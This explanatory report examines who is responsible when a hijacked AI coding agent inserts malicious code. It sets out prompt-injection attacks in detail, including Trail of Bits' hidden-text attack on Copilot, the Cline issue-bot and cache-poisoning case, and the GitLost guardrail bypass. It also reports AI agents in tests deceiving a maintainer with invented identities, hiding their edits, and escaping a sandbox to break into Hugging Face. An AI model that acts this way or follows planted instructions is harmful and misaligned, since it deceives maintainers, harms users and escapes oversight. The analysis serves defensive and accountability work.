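# Assigning responsibility when a hijacked AI agent inserts malicious code

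## What a hijacked coding agent is and who is involved

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase and, with permissions someone has delegated to it, edits files, runs commands or proposes changes. GitHub Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are well-known examples. These agents also read text written by strangers, who can sometimes hijack an agent by planting instructions that divert it from its task to their own purpose. If a hijacked agent adds malicious code (code meant to harm or to give unauthorised access) to a program, its users may lose data or money, and somebody has to decide who is responsible for the loss.

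Responsibility is hard to assign because several parties are involved. One company trained the AI model, another may have built the agent around it, someone else set the agent's permissions, and someone accepted the code change. The attacker is the most to blame but is usually unknown. Most of the relevant law is general law on computer crime, contracts, negligence and defective products, and much of it differs between the United States and the European Union.

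### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. The model cannot open a file by itself, so a surrounding program, called the harness, does that. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, written by a security researcher, describes how the two interact in the Copilot agent inside a widely used code editor. When the user types a request, the harness collects relevant files from the project, adds a list of available tools (such as reading a file, fetching a web page or running a command) and sends all of it to the model. If the model's reply names a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a finished answer.

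The harness and the model can come from different companies. For instance, OpenAI's Codex command-line agent does not depend on OpenAI's models, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026).

Agents differ in how much they do before a person looks at the work. GitHub, where many software projects keep their code, runs one version of Copilot on its own servers. A user assigns it an issue, which is an entry in the project's list of bug reports and feature requests. According to GitHub's *Application card*, the agent then works in a temporary environment, writes its changes to a separate branch of the code and opens a pull request, a proposal that a maintainer can merge or refuse. Other agents run on a developer's own machine and can act with all the permissions of the signed-in user, according to NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary*. The *Secure Coding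 with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit group that works on software security, says that many developers also let these agents proceed without confirming each step.

### Why text can act as an instruction

Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in content, such as a bug report, that an AI system reads during its task, so that the system follows them. It is indirect because the attacker never addresses the agent, which comes across the text while working for somebody else. OWASP says this can happen in issue descriptions, review comments, documentation files, error messages, release notes and web pages.

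The weakness lies in how a model takes in text. GitHub's researcher found that the code editor labels the system's standing instructions, the user's request and the output of tools separately, but the servers behind it combine them into a single text before the model processes them. Developers want the model to treat the user's request as an instruction and everything a tool returns as data. Training makes this likely, but nothing enforces it.

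Better training helps but does not prevent every attack. Among the models of mid-2025, the same researcher judged Claude Sonnet 4 the most thoroughly trained to resist hijacking, but could still trick it reliably. NVIDIA's researchers tested Cursor with a fake software library they had built. When an issue asked for a command that would download and run remote code, Cursor warned the user and refused. The researchers then put the same attack inside a package and proposed that package in a pull request. When Cursor was asked to review open pull requests, it installed the package to test it, which gave the researchers control of the machine even though no one had merged the pull request.

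Prompt injection may never be totally mitigated, according to a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. The agency's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes the language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", after the security term for a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it, and advises reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks. Programmers do know how to prevent SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a website runs as a database command. If the agency is right about prompt injection, a successful hijacking does not by itself prove that anyone was careless, but no company that sells or runs a coding agent can claim the risk was unexpected.

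### The Trail of Bits demonstration

In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits published a complete attack of this kind on GitHub Copilot's agent in *Prompt injection engineering for attackers*. The researchers targeted their own small web application for choosing a security vendor, in a public repository (a project's store of code and history) that Trail of Bits' *copilot-prompt-injection-demo* labels as a demonstration. The attack put no outsiders at risk, unlike the later Cline incident, in which unauthorised software reached users of another coding agent.

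The attack began with a polite feature request that praised the application and asked for Spanish and French versions. Any GitHub user can file such a request on a public project. The researchers hid a longer passage between the visible sentences, using markup that GitHub doesn't display on the page but the agent still receives. GitHub was already removing some kinds of hidden text before the agent saw it, so they went through the site's formatting options until they found one that got past the filter and left no odd gap on the page.

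The hidden passage imitated an earlier conversation in which the user had set extra requirements and the agent had agreed to them. The agent could not tell this imitation from the genuine labels in its prompt. One of the requirements was to download and run a script, presented as a security measure, and never to mention it. Copilot's agent works behind a firewall that blocks most of the internet, but the researchers stored their script on GitHub's own file-hosting service, which the firewall allows by default.

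The script tampered with the project's lock file, which records the exact version and download address of each outside package that a program uses. Software generates this file, and people seldom read it line by line. The researchers replaced the address of one legitimate package with that of an altered copy containing a backdoor, a hidden way in. The request for translations made a changed lock file look normal, because adding language support plausibly requires a new package. The agent did the translation work and opened a pull request that looked like a genuine response to the request. After the researchers accepted it and started the application, they could send commands to the machine running it, and they used one to read its list of user accounts.

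This shows that the route worked, but not how often it would work against strangers. Trail of Bits played both attacker and victim and gave no success rate, and no independent maintainer had to decide whether to merge. The researchers assumed that a reviewer would miss the altered address, based on their knowledge of how programmers behave. OWASP makes the same assumption, saying that reviewers concentrate on the change they asked for and overlook edits to lock files and other surrounding files.

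GitHub has since begun checking the agent's work automatically, a change announced in October 2025 in *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025). The checks look for vulnerable code and exposed passwords, and compare new packages with a database of known problems. That comparison might well have missed the Trail of Bits backdoor, which kept the name of a legitimate package and changed only where it came from. In November, GitHub (2025) wrote in a blog post on its security principles for agents that it "attempts" to strip text concealed by special characters or HTML tags before the agent receives it. This is the defence most relevant to the demonstration, though the post does not mention Trail of Bits.

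Other changes let projects remove a human check. A person must normally approve the run before Copilot's proposed code triggers a project's automated workflows, which may have access to passwords and other secrets. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to waive that approval (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). Since September, they have also been able to let Copilot's own code review count towards the approvals a project requires before merging (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). Both options are off by default, so switching one on is a choice that an investigator can later find and attribute to someone.

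### The parties

Seven parties can be involved in a case like this. The table lists the role each would have had if the demonstration had been a real attack.

| Party | What it controlled | What it could have known beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The request, the hidden text and the doctored package | Everything |
| Model developer, which trains the underlying model | How well the model resists planted instructions | That models sometimes follow them |
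| Agent vendor, which supplies the agent | What text reaches the model, which tools and sites the agent can use, and when it must wait for a person | That attackers hide instructions in issues |
| Deployer, who runs the agent on its own code | Whether to use the agent, and with what permissions and review rules | The general risk, from the vendor's documentation |
| Maintainer, who decides what enters the project | Which request to assign and which change to merge | The altered address, by reading the lock file; the hidden text, by opening the request's source |
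| Code-hosting platform | How requests appear on screen, who can file them, and which accounts and files stay online | That its pages conceal some text that software can read |
| Downstream user, who installs or builds on the software | Whether to install it and when to update | Very little, short of inspecting every package |

One organisation can fill several of these roles. GitHub was both agent vendor and platform in the demonstration, and a volunteer running a small project alone is often both deployer and maintainer. The vendor and platform roles can also be split between companies. GitHub now hosts agents from Anthropic and OpenAI and has extended its automatic checks to them (*Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026). If one of those agents were hijacked, its vendor would also be the model developer, while GitHub would be the platform and the supplier of a safety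 check that failed.

Public records show part of what GitHub, the agent's vendor, knew before the demonstration. It had documented a filter for hidden characters that might let users conceal harmful instructions in issues. In *Copilot or Coconspirator*, the researcher who writes as adnanthekhan also describes reporting a flaw to GitHub in May 2025, two days after the agent's public release. An attacker could file an innocent request, wait for the maintainer to assign it, swap in malicious text in the seconds before the agent read it, and then restore the original. GitHub blocked one part of the attack within days and closed the timing gap in July.

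That flaw matters for the maintainer too. In the Trail of Bits attack, a suspicious maintainer could have found the hidden passage by opening the source of the request. In the attack that adnanthekhan reported, the passage did not exist when the maintainer looked, so even a careful check at that stage would not have revealed it. The researcher distinguishes between what most people would not check and what nobody could check. Any judgement of the maintainer's conduct has to begin by establishing which situation applied.

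The deployer's role depends on how they configure the agent. GitHub's *About Copilot automations* describes a feature that starts the agent automatically, for example when someone opens an issue. The feature works only in private and internal repositories, and by default it ignores events triggered by people who lack permission to change the code. An owner can lift this second restriction, but a deployer who does so lets those people start the agent despite the documentation's warning that the default exists to reduce prompt injection.

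Downstream users have the least control and may bear much of the loss. Gumbley and Ryan note in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* that developers work with elevated privileges and feed components directly into live systems, so malicious code introduced during development can spread widely.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

Soon after Copilot's agent launched, LeadDev, a publication for software managers, asked whether Copilot, the reviewer or someone else is accountable when something goes wrong. There is no single answer because this combines at least four separate questions.

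Asking *who caused the harm* means asking which events led to it. The attacker wrote the instructions, the agent carried them out, the filter let them through, and the maintainer merged the result. If any one of these steps had not happened, the backdoor would not have arrived by that route. Someone can cause harm without being at fault, and software can be a cause even though nobody can sue it.

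Blame depends on what a party knew and could reasonably have done. The attacker is plainly to blame. Whether the vendor or the maintainer shares the blame depends on details such as a known gap in a filter or a safeguard that someone switched off.

The party that must pay may differ from the party at fault. The law can make a party pay even if it did nothing wrong, as some rules on defective products do. A contract can also excuse a party that was at fault from paying. A guilty attacker pays nothing if nobody can find them.

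Responsibility for fixing and reporting the malicious code falls largely to whoever can act. Only someone with control of the project can publish a clean version. The platform can take down the request and the attacker's account, and the vendor can repair the filter. A maintainer who did nothing wrong may still have to warn users that same day.

Companies and industry groups often answer one of these questions in words that seem to answer another. OWASP holds that the developer who accepts and commits AI-written code is responsible for it. This is a sensible working rule because it gives every change an owner who must maintain and repair it, but it does not establish that the owner owes a stranger compensation. GitHub writes "Copilot proposes; you decide" in the rules of its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. That rule determines which reports earn a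 reward, and a court would not have to treat it as a finding about fault.

Authorship records can cause the same confusion. Copilot's agent signs the changes it makes, and the record names the person who started the task as co-author. In a post, GitHub calls this "a clear chain of responsibility". The record is good evidence of who started the task, but if a hijacked agent inserted a backdoor, the change would carry the same signature and co-author, and the record would not name the person who wrote the malicious instructions. GitHub raises the difficulty in the same post, asking whether the directive comes from the person who filed the issue or the person who assigned it to Copilot.

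## Establishing what happened and what kind of failure it was

A signed change identifies the account that made it, so an investigator has to work backwards from the account to the text that steered the agent. A sensible order is to find the malicious change, then the account that committed it, the agent session that produced it, the text that steered that session, the permissions in force at the time, and any human approval. Several companies hold these records, and some keep them for only days or weeks. An attacker can also delete a few of the records.

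### The steps and the records

The malicious change may not appear in the project's source code. Version control stores every change to the source with its date and author, and an investigator can compare any two versions line by line. But many users install a finished package from a registry such as npm, the main one for JavaScript, and whoever uploads the package can add something that the source never contained. An investigator can detect this with build provenance, a signed statement linking a package to its source code and to the automated process that built it. Without it, the investigator has to compare the package with the last good release, file by file.

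The name on a commit is weak evidence of who made it, because Git, the version control system most projects use, accepts any name and email address in the author field. A cryptographic signature is stronger evidence because only someone with the right key can produce it, and the platform's audit log shows which account or access token was used to upload the change. According to its documentation, GitHub keeps an organisation's audit log for 180 days but keeps Git events for only seven. A company that finds a backdoor after a month may never learn which credential the intruder used if it has no copy of the log.

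The session log records what the agent received, which tools it called and what they returned. Without it, an investigator cannot distinguish a hijacked agent from one that made a mistake, or from a person using the agent's credentials. The raw commands matter more than the agent's description of them. *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026) describes a test attack on a copy of the repository of Cline, a coding agent. The decisive step appears in the log as "Install cline-agent-helper package", and only the command shows that the package came from a specific commit, which an outsider could have planted. Investigators also have limited time to collect these logs, because by default Claude Code deletes the transcripts on a developer's machine after 30 days, and GitHub deletes the logs of automated workflows after 90.

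A good session log includes the text that steered the agent. Without the log, the investigator has to look for that text where the attacker put it, and the attacker can usually edit or delete it there. In January 2026 an account called glthub-actions, imitating the name of GitHub's automation service, opened an issue in Cline's repository with instructions to an AI bot in the title. Five minutes later the account closed the issue and renamed it "user error". The issue no longer exists, but Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered the original title from GH Archive, an independent project that stores public activity on GitHub. The title pointed to a script on another page that the account had also deleted. According to the main text, Bargury could not recover the script, but a list of evidence at the end marks it as recovered. GH Archive does not cover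 private repositories, so a company attacked in one would not have this second copy.

To establish which permissions were in force, the investigator needs the configuration from the day of the incident. Version control keeps every past version of a settings file, but changes made on a website are recorded only in the audit log. Once that log expires, nobody can prove whether the deployer gave the agent too much access or the product exceeded what the deployer had allowed. A list of permissions can also understate what an agent could reach, as it did at Cline.

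GitHub records each approval in the pull request, with the reviewer's name and the time. The investigator has to check that the reviewer approved the version that was merged, because someone may have added a commit after the approval. When an agent runs on a developer's own machine, approval may be just a keypress when the agent asks to run a command. The session log is then the only evidence, and unless it shows which approvals were automatic, nobody can later show that a human made the decision.

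### Identifying agents and marking their work

Many of these records identify an account, but an agent often has no account of its own. If it uses the developer's login, the audit log attributes everything it does to the developer. Agents may also share a credential with each other. According to OpenAI's technical report on its agents' intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face, many OpenAI research agents used one credential for an internal software store. A log of that credential's use could not by itself identify which agent had acted. OpenAI stopped giving the credential to new research tasks in early July 2026, after agents had used it to obtain administrator access.

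In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. The paper proposes a demonstration project built on existing standards such as OAuth, which lets a program use someone's account within set limits and without the password. NIST asked for public comment on how an organisation can identify its agents, restrict what each may do, keep logs that nobody can alter, and link an agent's action to the person who authorised it. The paper is not binding. Good answers would make it much easier to establish which identity committed the code and what permissions it had. They would do less to reveal a hijacking, because a hijacked agent still has its genuine identity and acts within permissions that somebody gave it.

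Marks on commits have the narrower purpose of helping honest contributors and reviewers find AI-written changes. Claude Code adds a line naming Claude as co-author by default, but users can turn this off. The Linux kernel project asks contributors to name the AI tool in an "Assisted-by" line, and forbids agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, with which a person certifies the right to submit the code. These lines are ordinary text, so anyone can add, remove or forge them, and a commit without one may still be an agent's work. The signature that GitHub applies to its own hosted agent's changes is harder to fake, because a forger would need GitHub's key.

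### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source coding agent with several million installations. In December 2025, its maintainers added a different agent to their repository, a bot running on Anthropic's Claude that read and responded to incoming issues. The weakness was in this bot's setup, and Cline itself was not involved until the end.

The title of each new issue went straight into the bot's prompt. An attacker could write a title telling the bot to install a helper tool from a given address before doing anything else. A package can contain a script that npm runs during installation, so the attacker's code would start before the model could inspect it. In tests on a copy of the repository, adnanthekhan found that Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions in such a title every time.

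The bot's GitHub token let it do little more than read the code and write on issues, so it could not publish software. But workflows on a project's main branch share a cache, a store of files that saves time on later runs. Code running through the bot could fill this cache with more than 10 gigabytes of junk, which makes GitHub discard older entries. It could then put doctored files in their place. Since November 2025 GitHub has discarded entries immediately instead of once a day, so an attacker could do this in minutes. Cline's nightly build would later load the doctored files and run them with access to the tokens for publishing new versions. These tokens were meant for nightly test versions, but they also worked for the releases that ordinary users install.

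Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) confirms that this route was open. The table sets out the events in order, with times in UTC.

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the bot. Any GitHub user can trigger it, and it can run commands | Confirmed by Cline |
| 1 January 2026 | adnanthekhan reports the flaw privately and gets no answer, then or after three further attempts | The report's date and Cline's failure to act on it are confirmed by Cline |
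| 28 January | The account glthub-actions opens the issue aimed at the bot | Public archive, recovered by Bargury |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly builds fail in an unusual way, typical of a known cache-poisoning tool | Build records. That someone had poisoned the cache is an inference |
| 9 February | adnanthekhan publishes the flaw. Cline removes the bot within 30 minutes and replaces its tokens, but deletes the wrong npm token | Confirmed by Cline |
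| 10 to 11 February | An anonymous email says that stolen tokens still work. Cline, told of this, replies that it has revoked them all | Correspondence published by adnanthekhan |
| 17 February, 11:26 | Someone uses the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program | Confirmed by Cline |
| 17 February, 19:23 to 19:30 | Cline publishes a clean version, marks 2.3.0 as one to avoid and revokes the right token | Confirmed by Cline in a message to adnanthekhan |

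The bot was probably the way in, but nobody has shown this publicly. The issue of 28 January contained a workable attack on the bot, and the strange build failures began three days later. The published evidence does not include the log of the bot's run that day, or anything that ties the token theft to that run. The failures suggest a poisoned cache, and adnanthekhan calls the bot only the "most obvious path" to it. Other accounts are more confident. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states as fact that an unknown actor exploited the same flaw, and Bargury attributes both the theft and the release to glthub-actions with "high confidence". But a *Claude Code transcript* (2026) from Bargury's investigation still lists as an open question whether that account published the release or someone else had obtained the tokens. The log of the bot's run could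 settle much of this, but on GitHub's default settings it would have been lost by the end of April 2026 unless Cline saved a copy.

The issue aimed at the bot was posted 12 days before the public disclosure on 9 February, so the disclosure could not have given the attacker the idea, even though the release followed it by eight days. Bargury thinks the issue's author copied the method from the test repository, which adnanthekhan had left public. The researcher did not attack Cline's own repository, according to a statement collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. If the thief did come in through the bot, the theft must have happened by 9 February, when Cline removed the bot.

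The missed token was also harder to spot than it sounds, because npm's page for the organisation's tokens did not list it. Cline's staff checked that page after the replacement and saw no active tokens. They also audited the earlier releases and correctly found no unauthorised ones. But that audit could only show that nobody had misused the token yet, and the anonymous email had warned that the token still worked. Whether Cline was legally careless depends on what a court expects of a company in its position.

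The intruder, not an AI agent, wrote the line that reached users. It was a single instruction in the package's configuration that made npm install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on the user's machine. The main program file was unchanged from the previous version. If the intruder got in through the bot, the bot ran a stranger's code some weeks earlier, and a person or some other program then used the stolen token. The npm record for the release lists Cline's own publishing account, so a search for agent-made commits would have found nothing.

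Provenance was more useful here. StepSecurity, which sells software package monitoring, flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. Likhith (2026) explains in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* that the release came from an ordinary user account and had no provenance statement, while all earlier legitimate releases came from Cline's automated process and had one. This is hard to reconcile with The Hacker News (2026), which reports that Cline changed its publishing method after the incident to support this kind of automated, verifiable release. Perhaps the main releases already used the new method while the nightly ones still relied on a token. The discrepancy matters to users because a missing provenance statement is a warning only if earlier releases had one.

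About 4,000 downloads took place in the eight hours. The security company Socket, in a report listed by the AI Incident Database, put the program's usual traffic at around 90,000 downloads a week, or roughly 4,300 in eight hours, so the figure looks normal. The download count doesn't show how many people were affected, since automated systems also download packages, often repeatedly. However, Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations, according to The Hacker News.

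Cline maintains that it delivered no malicious code, because OpenClaw is a legitimate program. Likhith disagrees, because OpenClaw runs permanently in the background and can execute commands and read passwords. Likhith also points to a serious flaw in older versions of OpenClaw, but the added line specified the latest version, which should have included the fix. Nobody has shown that the intruder used OpenClaw to control a user's machine, and Bargury believes the release was a demonstration by someone who looks for security flaws. Even so, the intruder put a powerful program on other people's computers without their permission, and could have sent something much worse the same way.

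### Four kinds of case

Responsibility depends on who wrote the harmful code or instructions, and on whether there was an attacker at all. News reports tend to describe all such events as an AI agent going wrong, without making these distinctions.

| Kind of case | Who wrote the harmful code or instructions | Example | Whose conduct to examine, besides any attacker's |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent writes the malicious code | The agent, following planted text | The Trail of Bits demonstration, 2025 | The agent vendor, the deployer and the maintainer who merged the change |
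| The agent leaks the means to publish it | Someone with stolen credentials | Cline, February 2026 (probable) | The deployer, for the agent's permissions and the handling of credentials |
| The agent product is poisoned at source | An intruder in the vendor's own project | Amazon Q, July 2025 | The agent vendor, for the control of its releases |
| The agent acts badly with no attacker | The agent, pursuing the task it was given | The UK AI Security Institute's test and the Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | Whoever ran the agent, and the model developer |

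When the agent writes the malicious code, all six steps of the investigation apply, and the maintainer has at least a chance to see the change. In a case like Cline's, the thief uses a stolen credential to publish directly to npm, so the maintainers have no pull request to review. The investigator has to find out where the project stored the credential, what could access it and when it stopped working.

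Amazon Q Developer is Amazon's coding agent. In July 2025 an intruder added a prompt to the public source code of its VS Code extension, instructing the agent to wipe the user's files and delete their cloud resources. Amazon Web Services said in a security bulletin that month that a token in its build system had overly broad permissions. The intruder used the token to commit the prompt, and the company's automated process included it in version 1.84.0. The company found that a syntax error had kept the code from running, and it replaced the release.

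If the prompt had worked, the evidence on a victim's computer would have been misleading. The session log would have shown the user's own agent deleting files with the user's own permissions, much as it would if a web page or bug report had hijacked the agent. But the prompt came with the extension, not from anything the user opened or approved. To discover that, an investigator would have had to compare the installed extension with an earlier version, as well as read the session log.

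The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a case with no attacker. On 28 July 2026 its monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff had been testing seven models on simulated computer networks, and in 10 of the 122 runs agents had taken a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious sequence, an agent running on Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a public open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

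Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It had not told them to keep away from outsiders, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt made the task look impossible by legitimate means. The mistake does not fully explain the behaviour, because an agent also behaved this way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. When AISI published the report, its analysis had produced mixed results, and it could not yet say how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

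AISI could trace each action to a run and a model because it had the transcripts. The maintainer saw only the activity of some GitHub accounts, so the agent would have been hard to distinguish from a human attacker. The agent also planted instructions for other people's AI tools to read. If one of those tools had followed them, an AI agent in a government test would have hijacked it.

The same gap between the two sides' records delayed an explanation of the intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure, but did not say whose it was. OpenAI, a customer, contacted Hugging Face the next day to ask whether its data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI staff investigating an alert in the company's research systems found Hugging Face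 credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion. It had also found the same outside account and the address of an OpenAI server, which left little doubt that OpenAI's agents were connected to the intrusion.

OpenAI had been testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on exercises that involved exploiting security flaws. Some safeguards were off, and the test environment was meant to have no open internet access. According to OpenAI, the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in the internal software store. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold material relevant to their exercises, and used passwords and tokens that people had accidentally left public. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four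 private code repositories. That day they also changed one private repository and opened a draft pull request, which triggered an automated workflow that ran their code. The pull request was closed without being merged, so the change reached no users, and Hugging Face had found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. On 27 June staff traced suspicious network activity to one of these tests, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the software store. They shut that installation down and made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July, a day before agents reached the internet again. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Such records are the best evidence of what the operator knew and when, but they rarely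 exist when the attacker is a stranger.

An agent can also have internet access by mistake, without anyone deciding to allow it or the agent defeating a barrier. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude reached real systems during security tests built by an outside partner. The instructions said the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. All of these cases come from tests with safeguards removed, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a coding agent sold to the public would reach real systems in this way.

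## Whose authority was misused: the confused deputy

After finding in the records that a stranger's text steered an agent, an investigator has to explain how someone with no right to change the code got it changed. This is the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The term comes from an incident in the 1970s, and the programmer who described it also asked who was to blame.

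### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics and wrote them to a file in SYSX. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a home files licence, which let it write to any file in that directory.

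Tymshare also stored its billing records in SYSX. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had a licence for the directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records. The operating system would have blocked the customer from opening the file directly.

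Hardy rejects several checks that the compiler might have made. Refusing to write to other directories would have blocked customers who had good reasons to send output there. Refusing to write to SYSX would have blocked people who were entitled to put output in it, and the directory did not have that name when the programmers wrote the code. If the compiler had refused the billing file by name, someone would have had to update it whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Hardy concludes that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong when Tymshare added the licence. To notice the danger then, the staff would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

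Hardy thought the underlying fault was that the compiler had authority from two sources. The customer gave it some by running it, and Tymshare had given it the licence. It was supposed to use the licence only for the statistics and the customer's authority for the debugging output, but it had no way to indicate to the operating system which one it was using.

Tymshare's first repair let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two, and some authorities had nothing to do with files. Hardy's remedy is the capability, a reference that both identifies an object and carries permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing the file's name. A customer without permission to write to the billing file would have no capability for writing to it, and so could not give one to the compiler. The compiler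 would use a separate capability for its statistics.

The opposite of this is ambient authority, which *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) defines as an arrangement where a program only has to name a resource to act on it. Hardy's company, Key Logic, had built an operating system based on capabilities, so Hardy was not a neutral judge of the remedy. But the diagnosis does not depend on that product, and it fits coding agents well.

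### The same parts in a coding agent

| Part | Tymshare | Trail of Bits demonstration | Cline's issue bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deputy | The compiler | Copilot's agent | The bot running on Claude |
| Its authority | To write to any file in SYSX | To edit a branch and open a pull request | To run commands in a workflow that shared a cache with the nightly build |
| Party without that authority | A customer | A stranger who could file an issue | A stranger who could file an issue |
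| Request | A file name | Hidden text in a feature request | An issue title |
| Who gave the authority | Tymshare's staff | The maintainer who assigned the issue, within limits set by GitHub | Cline's maintainers |

In the Trail of Bits demonstration, the agent could not merge its own work, so the attacker also needed the maintainer's authority and could get it only by misleading the maintainer. The attack on Cline's bot did not require anyone's approval.

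Unlike Tymshare's customer, who ran the compiler, a stranger who writes a bug report does not run the agent. Security researchers disagree about whether "confused deputy" still applies. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves the term for cases where the agent's own user lacks a permission that the agent has, such as an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salary. Most hijackings of coding agents fall outside this definition, because the maintainer who started the agent was entitled to change the code. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses a broader definition that covers hijacking: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

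The choice of definition affects where an investigator looks. Under the narrow definition, the wrongdoer is a logged-in user whom the company can identify. In a hijacking, the logged-in user is probably a victim, and the request may have come from an account that no longer exists.

Some harmful acts by agents involve no confused deputy. When an agent in the UK AI Security Institute's test proposed malicious code to a public project, no outsider had asked it to, so nobody else was using the agent's authority.

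### What this implies for responsibility

Hardy wrote that the code saving the debugging output "cannot be blamed". If the same is true of a hijacked agent, the important question is who gave it so much authority and let strangers' text direct it. Cline's maintainers let any GitHub user trigger the bot and also let the bot run commands. Either choice alone would have been much less dangerous.

These decisions may belong to different parties, as they did in a leak known as GitLost. In July 2026 the security company Noma showed that a stranger could make an AI agent publish the contents of a private repository by filing an issue. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), the attack used GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature that starts an agent when something happens in a repository. Noma's test workflow could read the organisation's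 private repositories and post public comments. When the researchers filed an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive, the agent copied a file from a private repository into a public comment. The attack leaked data and added no malicious code, but it raises the same problem of assigning responsibility.

SiliconANGLE called GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) put more weight on the workflow's excessive permissions, which would make it largely the deployer's problem. There is evidence for both views. According to GitHub's FAQ, these workflows can read other repositories only if someone adds an access token, so the deployer made the leak possible. But GitHub's agent also had a guardrail, which blocked the planted instruction only until the researchers put "Additionally"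 in front of it. Noma proposed a warning in the documentation about sharing keys between repositories, and GitHub had not added one when The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* appeared.

The default settings could also mislead a careful deployer into thinking the agent is protected against strangers. According to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, only people with write access or higher can normally start one of these workflows. This restricts who can start the agent but not who can write the text it reads. In Noma's test, a stranger wrote the issue and an automated process assigned it, which started the workflow.

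In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) argues that users have to protect themselves from the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out, because vendors will not do it for them. This is sound advice, since a user who connects tools from several suppliers may be the only person who knows they are combined, but it is weaker as an argument about blame. Whoever grants a permission can foresee its misuse only by knowing everything the program might act on, and the vendor often knows this better than the deployer does. In the Trail of Bits attack, GitHub's agent received text that GitHub's own page did not display, which few deployers would have guessed.

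### Where the analogy fails

The compiler followed a fixed rule, so a programmer could have predicted from its code what it would do with a given file name and set of permissions. A language model interprets what it receives, so one added word can turn a refusal into compliance, as it did in GitLost. A vendor therefore cannot rule out an attack by testing one wording of it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent's authority may pass through several organisations and programs. The service that carries out an action may receive a valid credential but have no way to tell whose text prompted the action.

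Ordinary programs can keep data separate from commands, but language models do so unreliably. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 analysis from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts models with databases, where parameterised queries stop the database from running a user's data as a command. Language models have no equivalent, so David C argues that an ordinary confused deputy can be repaired but one built on a language model cannot. Designers should plan as if an attacker had direct access to every tool the model can use. If that risk is unacceptable, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

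Models have become harder to hijack since then. In August 2026 Willison discussed a test commissioned by Anthropic in which none of 720 attempts to hijack its newest models in Claude Code succeeded. He wanted more independent confirmation and suggested an attack that might still work. A package's instructions could tell developers to download some files with a particular command before running the package's tests, and that command could run a malicious program. Following setup instructions is a normal part of a coding agent's job, so even a model that could perfectly distinguish its user's words from everyone else's would have to act on some of what strangers wrote.

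A difference that matters more for malicious code is that the compiler wrote to the wrong file, whereas a hijacked agent can put a backdoor in the file it was asked to edit. Capabilities control which objects a program can use, but not whether what it writes there is safe. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves a similar limit for data leaks. If an agent is allowed to use a channel that outsiders can observe, no monitor that ignores the content and quantity of what the agent sends can prevent a leak through it.

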